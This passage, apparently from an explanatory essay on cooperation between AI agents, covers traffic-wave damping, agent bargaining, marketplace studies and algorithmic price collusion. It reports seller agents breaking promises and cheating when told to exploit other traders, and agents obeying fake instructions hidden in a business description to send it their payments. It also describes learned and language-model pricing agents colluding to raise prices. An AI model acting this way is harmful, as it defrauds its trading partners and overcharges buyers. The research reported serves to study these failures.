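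The random 10% make a fairer comparison. These considerate cars gained 3.45% and the selfish ones 3.78%. The gap of 0.33 percentage points is within the spread between runs, so an owner could lose little or nothing by choosing a considerate car. But if the gap is real, each owner would do slightly better with a selfish car while the others were considerate, and buyers might hesitate to choose a considerate one.

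The advantage of having an autonomous car may also depend on how many others have one. In *RouteRL*'s simulation of Manhattan, autonomous cars arrived sooner than human drivers under every reward tested, but the difference shrank when autonomous cars' share of traffic rose from 12.5% to 20%.

### Damping waves on a track

In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels backwards. This stop-and-go wave can form without an accident or a bottleneck. A driver who leaves a gap and keeps a steady speed can absorb the wave before it reaches the drivers behind.

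In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this with 21 or 22 real cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres long. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead safely and close any gap that opened. Waves appeared in every experiment. The researchers then changed how one car drove, using hand-designed rules. In experiment A, a computer controlled that car's speed, aiming for a target an observer supplied. In B, a trained human driver followed a similar rule. In C, a computer calculated the target from the car's own measurements.

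| Experiment | Fuel use | Hard braking | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: computer, outside target | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| B: trained human driver | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| C: computer, own measurements | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

These measurements cover all the cars on the track, not only the controlled one. They show that controlling one car in about twenty can smooth the traffic, and that a human driver can do much of this without automation. But the comparison is between the period when waves first appeared and the best period under control, which favours the method. In experiment A, traffic was smoothest at a target speed of 7.5 metres per second, and waves returned when the researchers raised the target to 8.

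### Damping waves on a highway

In November 2022 a research consortium called CIRCLES ran a trial with 100 partly automated cars in ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test for the CIRCLES Consortium* describes how the cars used several control methods. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician on the project, expected smoother journeys and lower fuel use but said the cars "will not eliminate congestion", according to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022).

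In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) analysed one of the cars during the morning rush hour on 16 November. Its hand-designed controller calculated three limits on acceleration and always applied the lowest. One limit kept a safe distance, another brought the car towards a target speed, and the third anticipated the movement of the car ahead. Roadside cameras tracked the surrounding traffic across four lanes.

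The variance of speeds, a measure of how much they fluctuate, was 50% lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car than in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and waves reappeared after about 600. This is direct evidence from a real road, but it comes from one car on one morning, and conditions in front of the car may have differed for other reasons. The effect was smaller than on the track, where speed variance fell by 96% in the best period of experiment A.

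Some of the other cars used controllers trained with reinforcement learning, described in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024). Summarizing earlier work in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) report that learned controllers cut carbon dioxide emissions by 12–16% in the field, compared with 35% in simulation. Even the field figure is partly calculated, because a model estimated emissions from how the vehicles moved.

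*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit Control System* (2025) reports on a learned system that sets the speed limits shown on road signs along the same highway as the CIRCLES trial. In both projects, the designers chose the agents' goals to benefit traffic as a whole. The results show that learned controllers can work on a real road, but not whether cars with competing owners would keep cooperating.

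To estimate how much smoothing could reduce emissions in real traffic, Ji and colleagues took nine weeks of rush-hour speeds from Interstate 24 and calculated a smoother version of each journey. Each version took as long as the original and never fell more than a tenth of a mile (160 metres) behind it. For passenger cars, carbon dioxide emissions fell by 10–14%, depending on the lane, and nitrogen oxides by 29–36%. The possible reductions for trucks were about twice as large. These reductions were calculated on the assumption that vehicles could plan around every wave, rather than measured in a fleet. Lower emissions would also mean cleaner air for people who live near the road, a benefit that travel times don't measure.

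The main obstacle is the gap that a smoothing car has to leave. Other drivers may move into it, and impatient ones may follow the car too closely, both of which earlier field experiments recorded. On the circular track nobody could cut in, and a car that calmed the traffic behind it soon met the same calmer traffic in front. On a highway, much of the benefit goes to the cars behind, while the car that leaves the gap may lose its place to another driver.

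## Trade and bargaining between agents

A buyer and a seller deal with each other directly, and neither gains unless both agree. Suppose the owner of a used bicycle would accept as little as €40 for it and a buyer would pay up to €60. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still trade. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their gains always add up to €20, the gains from trade.

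Now suppose each side's agent holds out for a gain of €12. The seller's agent refuses anything below €52, and the buyer's agent refuses anything above €48. No price satisfies both, so they make no deal and neither owner gains anything, although an even split would have given each €10.

The payoff tests described earlier show what kind of conflict this is. Suppose an agent can be firm, insisting on €12, or flexible, taking whatever a firm agent leaves. Two flexible agents meet at €50. The gains in euros are these, with the seller's first:

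| | Buyer's agent flexible | Buyer's agent firm |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent flexible | 10, 10 | 8, 12 |
| Seller's agent firm | 12, 8 | 0, 0 |

An agent does better by being firm against a flexible agent (T = 12, R = 10) but worse by being firm against a firm one (P = 0, S = 8). This is greed without fear, as in Chicken. The game narrowly fails the requirement that 2R be larger than T + S, because both equal 20. Bargaining over a price is therefore a mixed-motive interaction but not strictly a social dilemma. The agents' combined payoff is 20 if one or both give way, and 0 if neither does.

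Deals fail more often when firmness can win more. Suppose a firm agent insists on €12, and the other agent is firm with probability q. A flexible agent can then expect 10 − 2q euros and a firm one 12 − 12q. These are equal when q is 0.2, so if each agent is firm one time in five, neither can gain by changing how often it is firm, and 4% of deals fail. If a firm agent insists on €18 instead, the same calculation gives four times in five, and 64% of deals fail.

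Real traders also don't know each other's limits. Suppose the seller can name only one price and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be €45 or €60. Asking €45 brings a certain gain of €5, while asking €60 brings €20 half the time, or €10 on average. A selfish seller asks €60 and loses half the sales. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both limits are private, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Two agents that honestly revealed their limits could secure every such deal, but an honest seller facing a selfish buyer would get an offer barely above €40.

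Agents that hold out or cheat fail to cooperate with their trading partner. An agent that buys the wrong thing lacks competence, and being more willing to cooperate would not help it. If a strong agent gets a good price from a weak one, the deal still creates the full €20 of value but divides it unequally. Cooperation here means cooperation between buyer and seller, since sellers who cooperate to fix prices harm buyers.

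### Holding out in practice

People often fail to reach deals that would benefit both sides. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (2025) estimates that for the median product on eBay, 37% of negotiations end without a deal even though the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Language models do better in simulation. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues had five models from 2025 play 15,000 negotiations. When a deal could benefit both sides, the models reached one 86–98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. The comparison with eBay is loose, because a real buyer who walks away can often find the same product elsewhere.

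A seller can open with a high price and still concede quickly. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 first asked for about three times its minimum price, far more than any other model, but then lowered its price faster than the others. It closed 95.6% of the possible deals and took 77% of the gains from them.

Training can produce an agent that holds out for a better price. Bergemann and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. As a seller against GPT-4.1, it then closed only 49% of possible deals, compared with 97% before training. It took a larger share of each deal, but the trained sellers' share was at most 68% in any price range. Even at that share, it would have captured only about a third of all the possible gains, less than the 38% it captured before training, so its toughness hurt both sides. Further training by reinforcement learning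 raised the deal rate to 99% but returned its share of each deal to about 40%. The model learned to close deals because the reward for walking away was zero, even when walking away was right.

Hostility between agents is also associated with failed negotiations. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), 330 of 1,080 negotiations between driving agents ended without agreement. Conflict escalated in all of these, but in only 2.7% of the successful negotiations. Pairs with fairness-oriented goals generally reached agreement more often than pairs of aggressive agents.

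An owner who chooses a friendly agent may still get worse terms in each deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between agents using instructions written by 253 competitors. Agents with warmer instructions made more deals but claimed less value in each, while dominant agents claimed more. In negotiations over several issues at once, such as a lease, the extra deals outweighed the worse terms, so warm agents earned more overall. Because each competitor wrote their own instructions, warm agents may also have differed in other ways.

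### Who goes first

After agreeing on a price, the buyer and seller must still carry out the trade. Suppose the buyer pays €50 before the seller sends the bicycle. An honest seller gains €10, but a seller who keeps both the money and the bicycle gains €50, and the buyer loses €50. A buyer who expects this will not pay, and the €20 gain from trade is lost. If the seller ships first, the buyer can cheat instead.

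Repeat business can remove the temptation. If a cheated buyer never returns, the threshold derived earlier for cooperation in repeated games applies to the seller:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (50 − 10)/(50 − 0) = 0.8

The seller stays honest if the next sale is worth at least 80% as much to them as the same sale today. Someone selling their only bicycle doesn't expect another sale, so they don't have this reason to be honest.

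Ratings extend this protection to strangers, because a seller who cheats one buyer also loses business from others. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured what a good rating is worth. An established dealer sold matched pairs of vintage postcard lots, with one lot in each pair chosen at random to be sold under his own highly rated name and the other under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more under the established name.

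A seller who starts again under a new name loses 8.1% on each sale, or about €4 on a €50 bicycle. If the seller first cheated a buyer by keeping a bicycle worth €40, it would take ten more sales for these losses to cancel the gain. The real number is probably higher, since the new name soon earns ratings of its own. By this estimate, ratings deter regular dealers from cheating much better than occasional sellers. One or two complaints also had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay the dealer's new identities.

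In *How Effective are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) found that feedback made trade between strangers in a laboratory market substantially more efficient. But they also describe ratings as a kind of public good, because a buyer who takes the trouble to leave one mainly helps later buyers. Partners who trade repeatedly don't have this problem, since each already knows how the other behaved.

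### When one side has the better agent

An agent can trade honestly and still get its owner a poor price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this with real goods. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees in San Francisco a $100 budget each. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and an agent then traded for each of them without consulting them again. In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The agents sometimes lacked information they needed about their owners, and one bought a snowboard identical to the one its owner already had.

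Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and employees exchanged goods according to only one of them. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two versions, including the real one. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the owner and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer both times. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

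In the survey, people with the weaker agent showed no clear sign of noticing their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = .345). With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a real preference. But participants had seen their results from all four markets before answering, without knowing which model had represented them, so the disadvantage was at least not obvious.

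The $2.68 difference reflects unequal bargaining power, not a failure of cooperation. An extra $2.68 for the seller is $2.68 less for the buyer, so the total gain from the deal is unchanged. Haiku's owner probably would not have done better if Haiku had been more cooperative, but might have if Opus had been more considerate.

A stronger model does not always win the larger share of the gains from a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. Among OpenAI's models, a stronger buyer got slightly more of the gains than a weaker one did from the same seller (37.9% against 35.2%). But Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' best models.

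Instructions also mattered much more in Liang and Xu's study than in Anthropic's market, where telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Most of the variation they could explain came from how patient the prompt told each side to be. Their prompts gave exact patience figures that both sides could see, while Anthropic's employees only described a style of haggling.

The agents in the supply study reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but in 19.2% of the weakest models' negotiations, one party accepted a contract that was worse for it than no deal. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the most capable. An agent's owner would not want it to cooperate at a loss, and the remedy is an automatic check on profit.

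### Mistakes in larger markets

With many sellers, an agent also has to choose whom to deal with. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for up to 100 customers looked for a restaurant or contractor among 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities at the lowest price. The researchers measured welfare as the value customers received minus what they paid, which excludes the businesses' profits.

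When the search tool showed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible outcome. With an ordinary search tool, welfare fell as the list of results grew. Going from three results to 100 cut welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

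The agents also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and market, they chose the first offer 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The gap was smallest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, but an agent with this habit would miss a better offer that came later. Businesses would then have more reason to answer quickly than to improve their service or lower their prices.

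These are failures of competence, because they hurt the agents' own customers. Bansal and colleagues also attribute the lost welfare to agents' mistakes rather than conflicting incentives. But incompetent buyers make cheating more profitable for sellers. When a business hid fake instructions in its description, GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent it all their payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune.

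Later results on the effect of option order are mixed. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same 3,600 choices between New York hotels. Five models, all small, picked the first-listed hotel 88–100% of the time, while the other 23 responded to what the hotels offered. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit of shopping agents, still found a strong bias towards the first option. The models in *PriceBench* saw all the options at once, so its results do not show whether newer agents wait for later offers.

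Agents may also settle for a deal that falls short of the largest possible joint gain. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), agents agreed easily, but their contracts came close to that maximum only 21.2% of the time for Claude and 14.5% for GPT-5.4. The cause is probably weak problem-solving, since neither side benefits when both overlook a possible gain, but agents that hide their priorities from each other could also miss it.

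### Broken promises, by mistake or on purpose

*BazaarBench* helps distinguish mistakes from fraud when agents break promises, by giving them different instructions in otherwise identical markets. The ordinary instructions told sellers to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. Even so, 15% of their agreed deals went through with an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than they had stated. All five models tested promised the same item to several buyers. The platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so sellers had to keep track of what they had already promised. Much of this looks like poor bookkeeping, which a stock list could fix.

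Deadlines and sales targets raised the number of attempted double promises from 71 to 107, although nobody had told the agents to break a rule. Telling sellers to exploit other traders raised the share of bad deals from 15% to 33%. For GPT-5.4 the share rose from 14% to 55%, but for GPT-5.5 it rose only from 13% to 16%. The increase is a failure of cooperation, and whoever gives such an order is partly responsible for it.

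Cheating appeared to raise average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of items the sellers had never held. Earnings were then recalculated on the assumption that any buyer who inspected the goods before confirming would notice a problem and refuse them. They came to $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to exploit others, so inspection would remove nearly all the profit from cheating.

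## Cooperation that harms outsiders: price collusion

Customers benefit when sellers fail to cooperate. Two shops that compete for the same buyers can each gain by undercutting the other, which lowers the price buyers pay. If the shops cooperate, both can charge more. Collusion is cooperation among sellers or bidders that raises their profits at the expense of those they deal with. The strongest objection to making agents cooperative is that their joint gain can be other people's loss, as it is in collusion.

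### A cartel in numbers

Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them €20. At a price of p euros, customers buy 100 − p lamps a week. Competition pushes the price down to €20, so customers buy 80 lamps. On average, a lamp is worth €40 more to them than they pay, so they gain €3,200 a week, while the shops break even.

If the shops act as one, their joint profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), which is highest at a price of €60. They sell 40 lamps and earn €1,600, while the buyers' gain falls to €800. Total welfare is €2,400 instead of €3,200. Of the €2,400 that buyers lose, €1,600 goes to the shops. The other €800 is lost because 40 lamps that buyers valued at more than their cost stay unsold.

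To see why this counts as cooperation, suppose each shop can charge either €60 or €40. The cheaper shop gets all the customers, and the shops split them if their prices are equal.

| | First shop's profit | Second shop's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge €60 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 2,400 |
| First charges €40, second €60 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Both charge €40 | 600 | 600 | 1,800 | 3,000 |

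The shops' payoffs, T = 1,200, R = 800, P = 600 and S = 0, pass every test for a Prisoner's Dilemma, with charging €60 as the cooperative choice. If the shops meet every week and both play Grim Trigger, they can keep the price at €60 whenever their discount factor is at least (1,200 − 800)/(1,200 − 600), or two-thirds. But these payoffs exclude the buyers, and once buyers are included, the total payoff is lowest when the shops cooperate.

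An agent trained like Lerer and Peysakhovich's cooperative agents, to maximise the players' summed payoff, would charge €60. At the well, the same training would lead to light pumping, which also leaves more groundwater for the village. Nothing in the agents' rewards distinguishes the two cases.

### How pricing programs learned to punish price cuts

Programs can learn to collude without instructions to do so, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their main simulation, two Q-learning programs sold similar but not identical products. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. That made 225 possible situations. After each round, a program updated its estimate of the long-run profit from the price it had just charged in that situation:

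new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and the discount factor δ was 0.95. The last term lets a program learn that cutting its price can raise its profit now but lower it later. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time.

Calvano and colleagues measured collusion as the share of a monopolist's extra profit, above the competitive level, that the sellers captured, so 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits. The programs averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how long they experimented.

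High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to discover the benefit of undercutting. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. Punishment made the price cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish, and they priced almost competitively.

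This is conditional cooperation, the same behaviour that made the tit-for-tat agent a good partner in Coins. Learners in other dilemmas often drift to defection, and these programs probably avoided it partly because they experimented for a very long time.

The slow learning is also the main reason to doubt that such programs would collude in practice. In one typical setting, they took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. At five minutes a round, that is about eight years, although prices began to rise well before then. The programs also learned behavior that was largely specific to their partner. When trained programs faced new rivals, the score fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Collusion weakened with more sellers but did not disappear. The score was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

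### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known field evidence. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, and software that learns to set prices became widely available to them in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in the stations' behaviour.

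Clark and Ershov (2023) describe the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers tracked how often each station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and the weather. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

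Adopters might have raised their margins anyway, for instance because they had better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. A brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology, and that decision should not depend on conditions at one station.

Adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15% on average. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since better demand prediction alone should have helped lone stations too.

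Stations in fully adopting markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A station has little to gain from undercutting if it expects its rival to match the cut immediately. The 2021 draft of the paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues reports that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, and eventually rose by 3.2 cents per litre. The delay is consistent with programs that needed time to learn. The draft put the average effect across all adopters at 9%, compared with 15% in the later version, so that figure is sensitive to the method. The contrast between full and partial adoption appears in both versions.

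This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because real customers paid the higher prices. But the researchers inferred which stations had the software and could not inspect the software itself. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier. If they did, the supplier might have coordinated prices itself. The researchers knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

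### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without years of practice in a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 rounds, each model received the prices and its own sales from up to 100 past rounds, along with its own earlier notes, and set a price. The models could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

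The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit. The first also included a reminder to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but the first set led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. An owner could easily write the first set without intending to collude.

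The models' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. To test this, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup on average. Concern about a price war therefore raises prices, but by this measure it explains only a small part of the effect. The researchers report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

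*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) replicated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using the same two sets of instructions, and found less collusion. Under the first set, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. Under the second, the average price was below the competitive level.

How a firm connects the model to the market also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, where undercutting wins every customer. Models that set a price every round after reading the full history of both sellers' prices could keep prices high. Other models received only a summary of their own results and chose a range of prices to draw from for the next 25 rounds. When these models competed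 with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. A regulator that examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

### Sellers that differ from each other

In most of these experiments, the sellers were copies of one program, but real competitors may use different ones. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the sellers one feature at a time, mostly using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told patient sellers to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted sellers to maximise it over a short one.

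| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices, one with less | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
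| Five patient models | 3% |

The theory of repeated games predicts the first drops. Every seller's discount factor has to meet the threshold, so one short-sighted seller can make collusion unprofitable to sustain. A seller that cannot see rivals' past prices cannot detect a price cut or credibly threaten to punish it. A difference in model size did not cause a similar drop, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The three-seller result is surprising, though part of it may reflect a lower starting point, since the competitive price usually falls as sellers join a market.

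Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested the cheapest model from each of four companies, with little or no reasoning, in markets with four sellers. On Calvano and colleagues' profit measure, markets with four copies of Claude scored 79%, Gemini 72%, DeepSeek 24% and GPT zero or below. Mixing the models did not by itself reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, because Gemini opened with the highest price. Markets that included Claude were less collusive than expected. Only the market with one copy of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

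The two studies are compatible because Keppo and colleagues got their largest drops by giving sellers different goals, information or learning methods, while Lee gave every model the same goal and information. Relying on competing sellers to use AI from different companies therefore looks like weak protection for buyers.

Lee's ranking also resembles some results on social dilemmas. Claude models were among the most cooperative in the tests by Li and Shirado and by Affonso, and GPT-5 Nano, the GPT model in Lee's markets, was the least cooperative in Affonso's. We would expect this resemblance if models that are generally readier to cooperate are also readier to cooperate with competitors. It is only suggestive, however, because the Claude models were different versions.

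GPT's customers did not get a good deal, despite its low score. Its prices drifted above the monopoly level, so high that the sellers lost business. A price of €80 in the lamp market would have a similar effect. The shops would earn €1,200, less than at €60, and buyers would gain only €200. A measure based on sellers' profits can miss harm to buyers when high prices also hurt the sellers.

### High prices without threats

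*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that banning pricing programs that make threats would not be enough to prevent high prices. In the paper's model, one seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run does at least as well as the best single fixed price would have. The other seller draws its prices at random with fixed probabilities and never reacts to its rival, so it cannot make threats.

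A small example shows how prices can still stay high. Suppose one customer arrives each day and buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to €100, and the product costs nothing to make. The random seller charges €100 on half of the days and €49 on the other half. The learning seller has two sensible options:

- Charge €48 and sell every day, which earns €48 a day.
- Charge €99 and sell on half of the days, which earns €49.50 a day on average.

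The learner comes to charge €99. The random seller makes the sale on the days it charges €49, and averages €24.50 a day. Customers pay €74 on average, although competition should have driven the price close to zero. If the random seller charged €98 every day instead, the learner would learn to charge €97. Occasional undercutting is profitable because it is too rare to teach the learner to lower its price.

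With a better-chosen list of prices, the two sellers earn nearly equal amounts. For a stricter type of no-regret algorithm, called no-swap-regret, the paper proves that some fixed list puts the two sellers in equilibrium, meaning neither gains by switching to a different algorithm. The high prices can therefore last even if both sellers pursue their own profit as well as they can.

Researchers disagree about whether this is collusion. Many economists use the word only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, the computer scientist Jason Hartline argues that collusion requires at least two participants, so a single seller must be able to avoid it by its own actions. He and his colleagues had shown that prices become competitive when both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms. In his view, the seller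 that ignores its rival causes the problem. Buyers pay the same high price whether or not it is called collusion.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics argue that collusion depends on unusual conditions. Bichler and colleagues tested seven learning algorithms in pairs, with identical products. After ten million rounds, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded one algorithm, UCB. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum. This comparison did not include Q-learning, and Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners scored above 77% even with identical products, so the choice of learning method matters a great deal.

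Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, examine whether sellers could profit from ignoring their rivals' prices, as some earlier research had suggested. Their model includes random changes in demand, which many theoretical studies leave out. Sellers that took rivals' prices into account earned more than those that ignored them, and when all sellers took them into account, prices became competitive. This makes high prices caused by sellers ignoring their rivals less of a concern. But apart from small experiments, the sellers in the model choose the price that brings the most revenue in the current round. They do not plan to punish price cuts later, so the model offers little evidence about sellers that do.

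The simulated markets are also simple. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that a real seller may cut its price because its costs are lower, not to steal customers, and a rival may not know which. Rivals would then find it harder to punish only the cuts meant to steal customers. When they tested complications such as uneven costs and uncertain demand one at a time, collusion weakened but did not disappear. However, a real market has many such complications at once.

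In October 2026, Wu and Zeevi called the empirical evidence sparse, while Lee called it substantial, though both relied partly on the same field studies of German petrol stations and of repricing on Amazon. Fish and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than others. That is a correlation, and such firms may differ in other ways. The evidence shows that learning programs can collude and probably have in at least one real market, but not how often they do.

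### What the law covers

Competition law in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union mainly targets agreements between competitors. The central US provision, the Sherman Act, bans conspiracies in restraint of trade. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. The UK's Competition Act 1998 has a similar rule. These laws are hard to apply to programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating.

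The clearest case is an agreement that software carries out. *AI and collusion*, published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in March 2026, gives the example of two online poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the agreement. The CMA calls such conduct unambiguously illegal. Competitors that agreed to use agents trained on their combined profits would probably fall into this group too.

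Competitors can also break the law by sharing confidential information through a common supplier. The CMA warns that this can be illegal in the UK even if the firms never contact each other, and that the supplier may be liable too. In the US, the Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Keppo and colleagues, the case targeted information sharing between competitors.

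The hardest case for competition law is the one in the experiments, where each seller adopts a program independently and the programs settle on high prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues wrote in 2024 that liability under the Sherman Act had been understood to require an express agreement. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that adopting pricing software independently would not break the competition laws of most jurisdictions. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that Article 101 liability might extend to the firms that supply pricing software if evidence of harm emerged. UK law is more flexible because it lets the CMA investigate a whole market and remedy high prices that result from coordination without proving that the firms reached an understanding.

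Courts have focused on communication partly because high prices are weak proof of collusion and people's pricing strategies are hidden. A program's strategy is easier to examine, because an investigator can run it in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and see how it responds. But this test would not catch the seller that ignores its rivals. A rule that punished only the price leader would also miss the sellers that profited most in Lee's results. The model that pushed prices up earned the least of the three collusive models, while the others undercut it slightly and took more of the sales.

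A firm can therefore stay within the law while its agents overcharge customers. An owner or developer who wants to know whether cooperation does good needs a separate test.

### Counting everyone affected

Suppose a designer gives the lamp shops' agents a reward equal to the shops' joint profit plus w times the buyers' gain. The price that maximises this reward is

p = (120 − 100w)/(2 − w)

The price is €60 when the buyers are given a weight of 0, about €47 when the weight is 0.5, and €20 when it is 1. The agents are equally cooperative towards each other in all three cases.

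Giving everyone equal weight does not settle every case, because a larger total can still leave one group much worse off. Suppose the shops can cut their cost per lamp from €20 to €4, but only by merging. The merged firm would charge €52, earn €2,304 and leave buyers with a gain of €1,152. The total of €3,456 is higher than the €3,200 under competition, but the buyers' gain is almost two-thirds lower. Adding up the gains cannot determine whether that is fair.

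We can therefore test whether an outcome is cooperative by estimating how much each group of players or outsiders gains or loses compared with no cooperation among the players, and by looking at the separate figures as well as the total. Without the cost saving, the lamp shops fail this test, because buyers lose €2,400 and the shops gain only €1,600. The farmers who hold back at the well pass, because they harvest more and leave more water for the village.

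## Designing the agent to cooperate

Restraint at the well benefits both farmers and the village, but the designer of one farm's agent does not control the agent on the other farm. The neighbour's agent may cooperate, cheat, or learn to do either. A good agent therefore has to cooperate with willing partners without letting others gain by cheating it.

### What tit-for-tat gets right

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. Lerer and Peysakhovich took four requirements for their own agent from this strategy. The agent should begin by cooperating, avoid being exploited, and return to cooperation after a breach. It should also behave simply enough for a partner to understand, because a partner that cannot tell which actions bring punishment has no clear reason to change.

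The table shows the farmers' harvests over ten seasons without discounting, with the first farmer's figure first.

| First farmer | Neighbour always pumps lightly | Neighbour always pumps heavily | Neighbour plays tit-for-tat |
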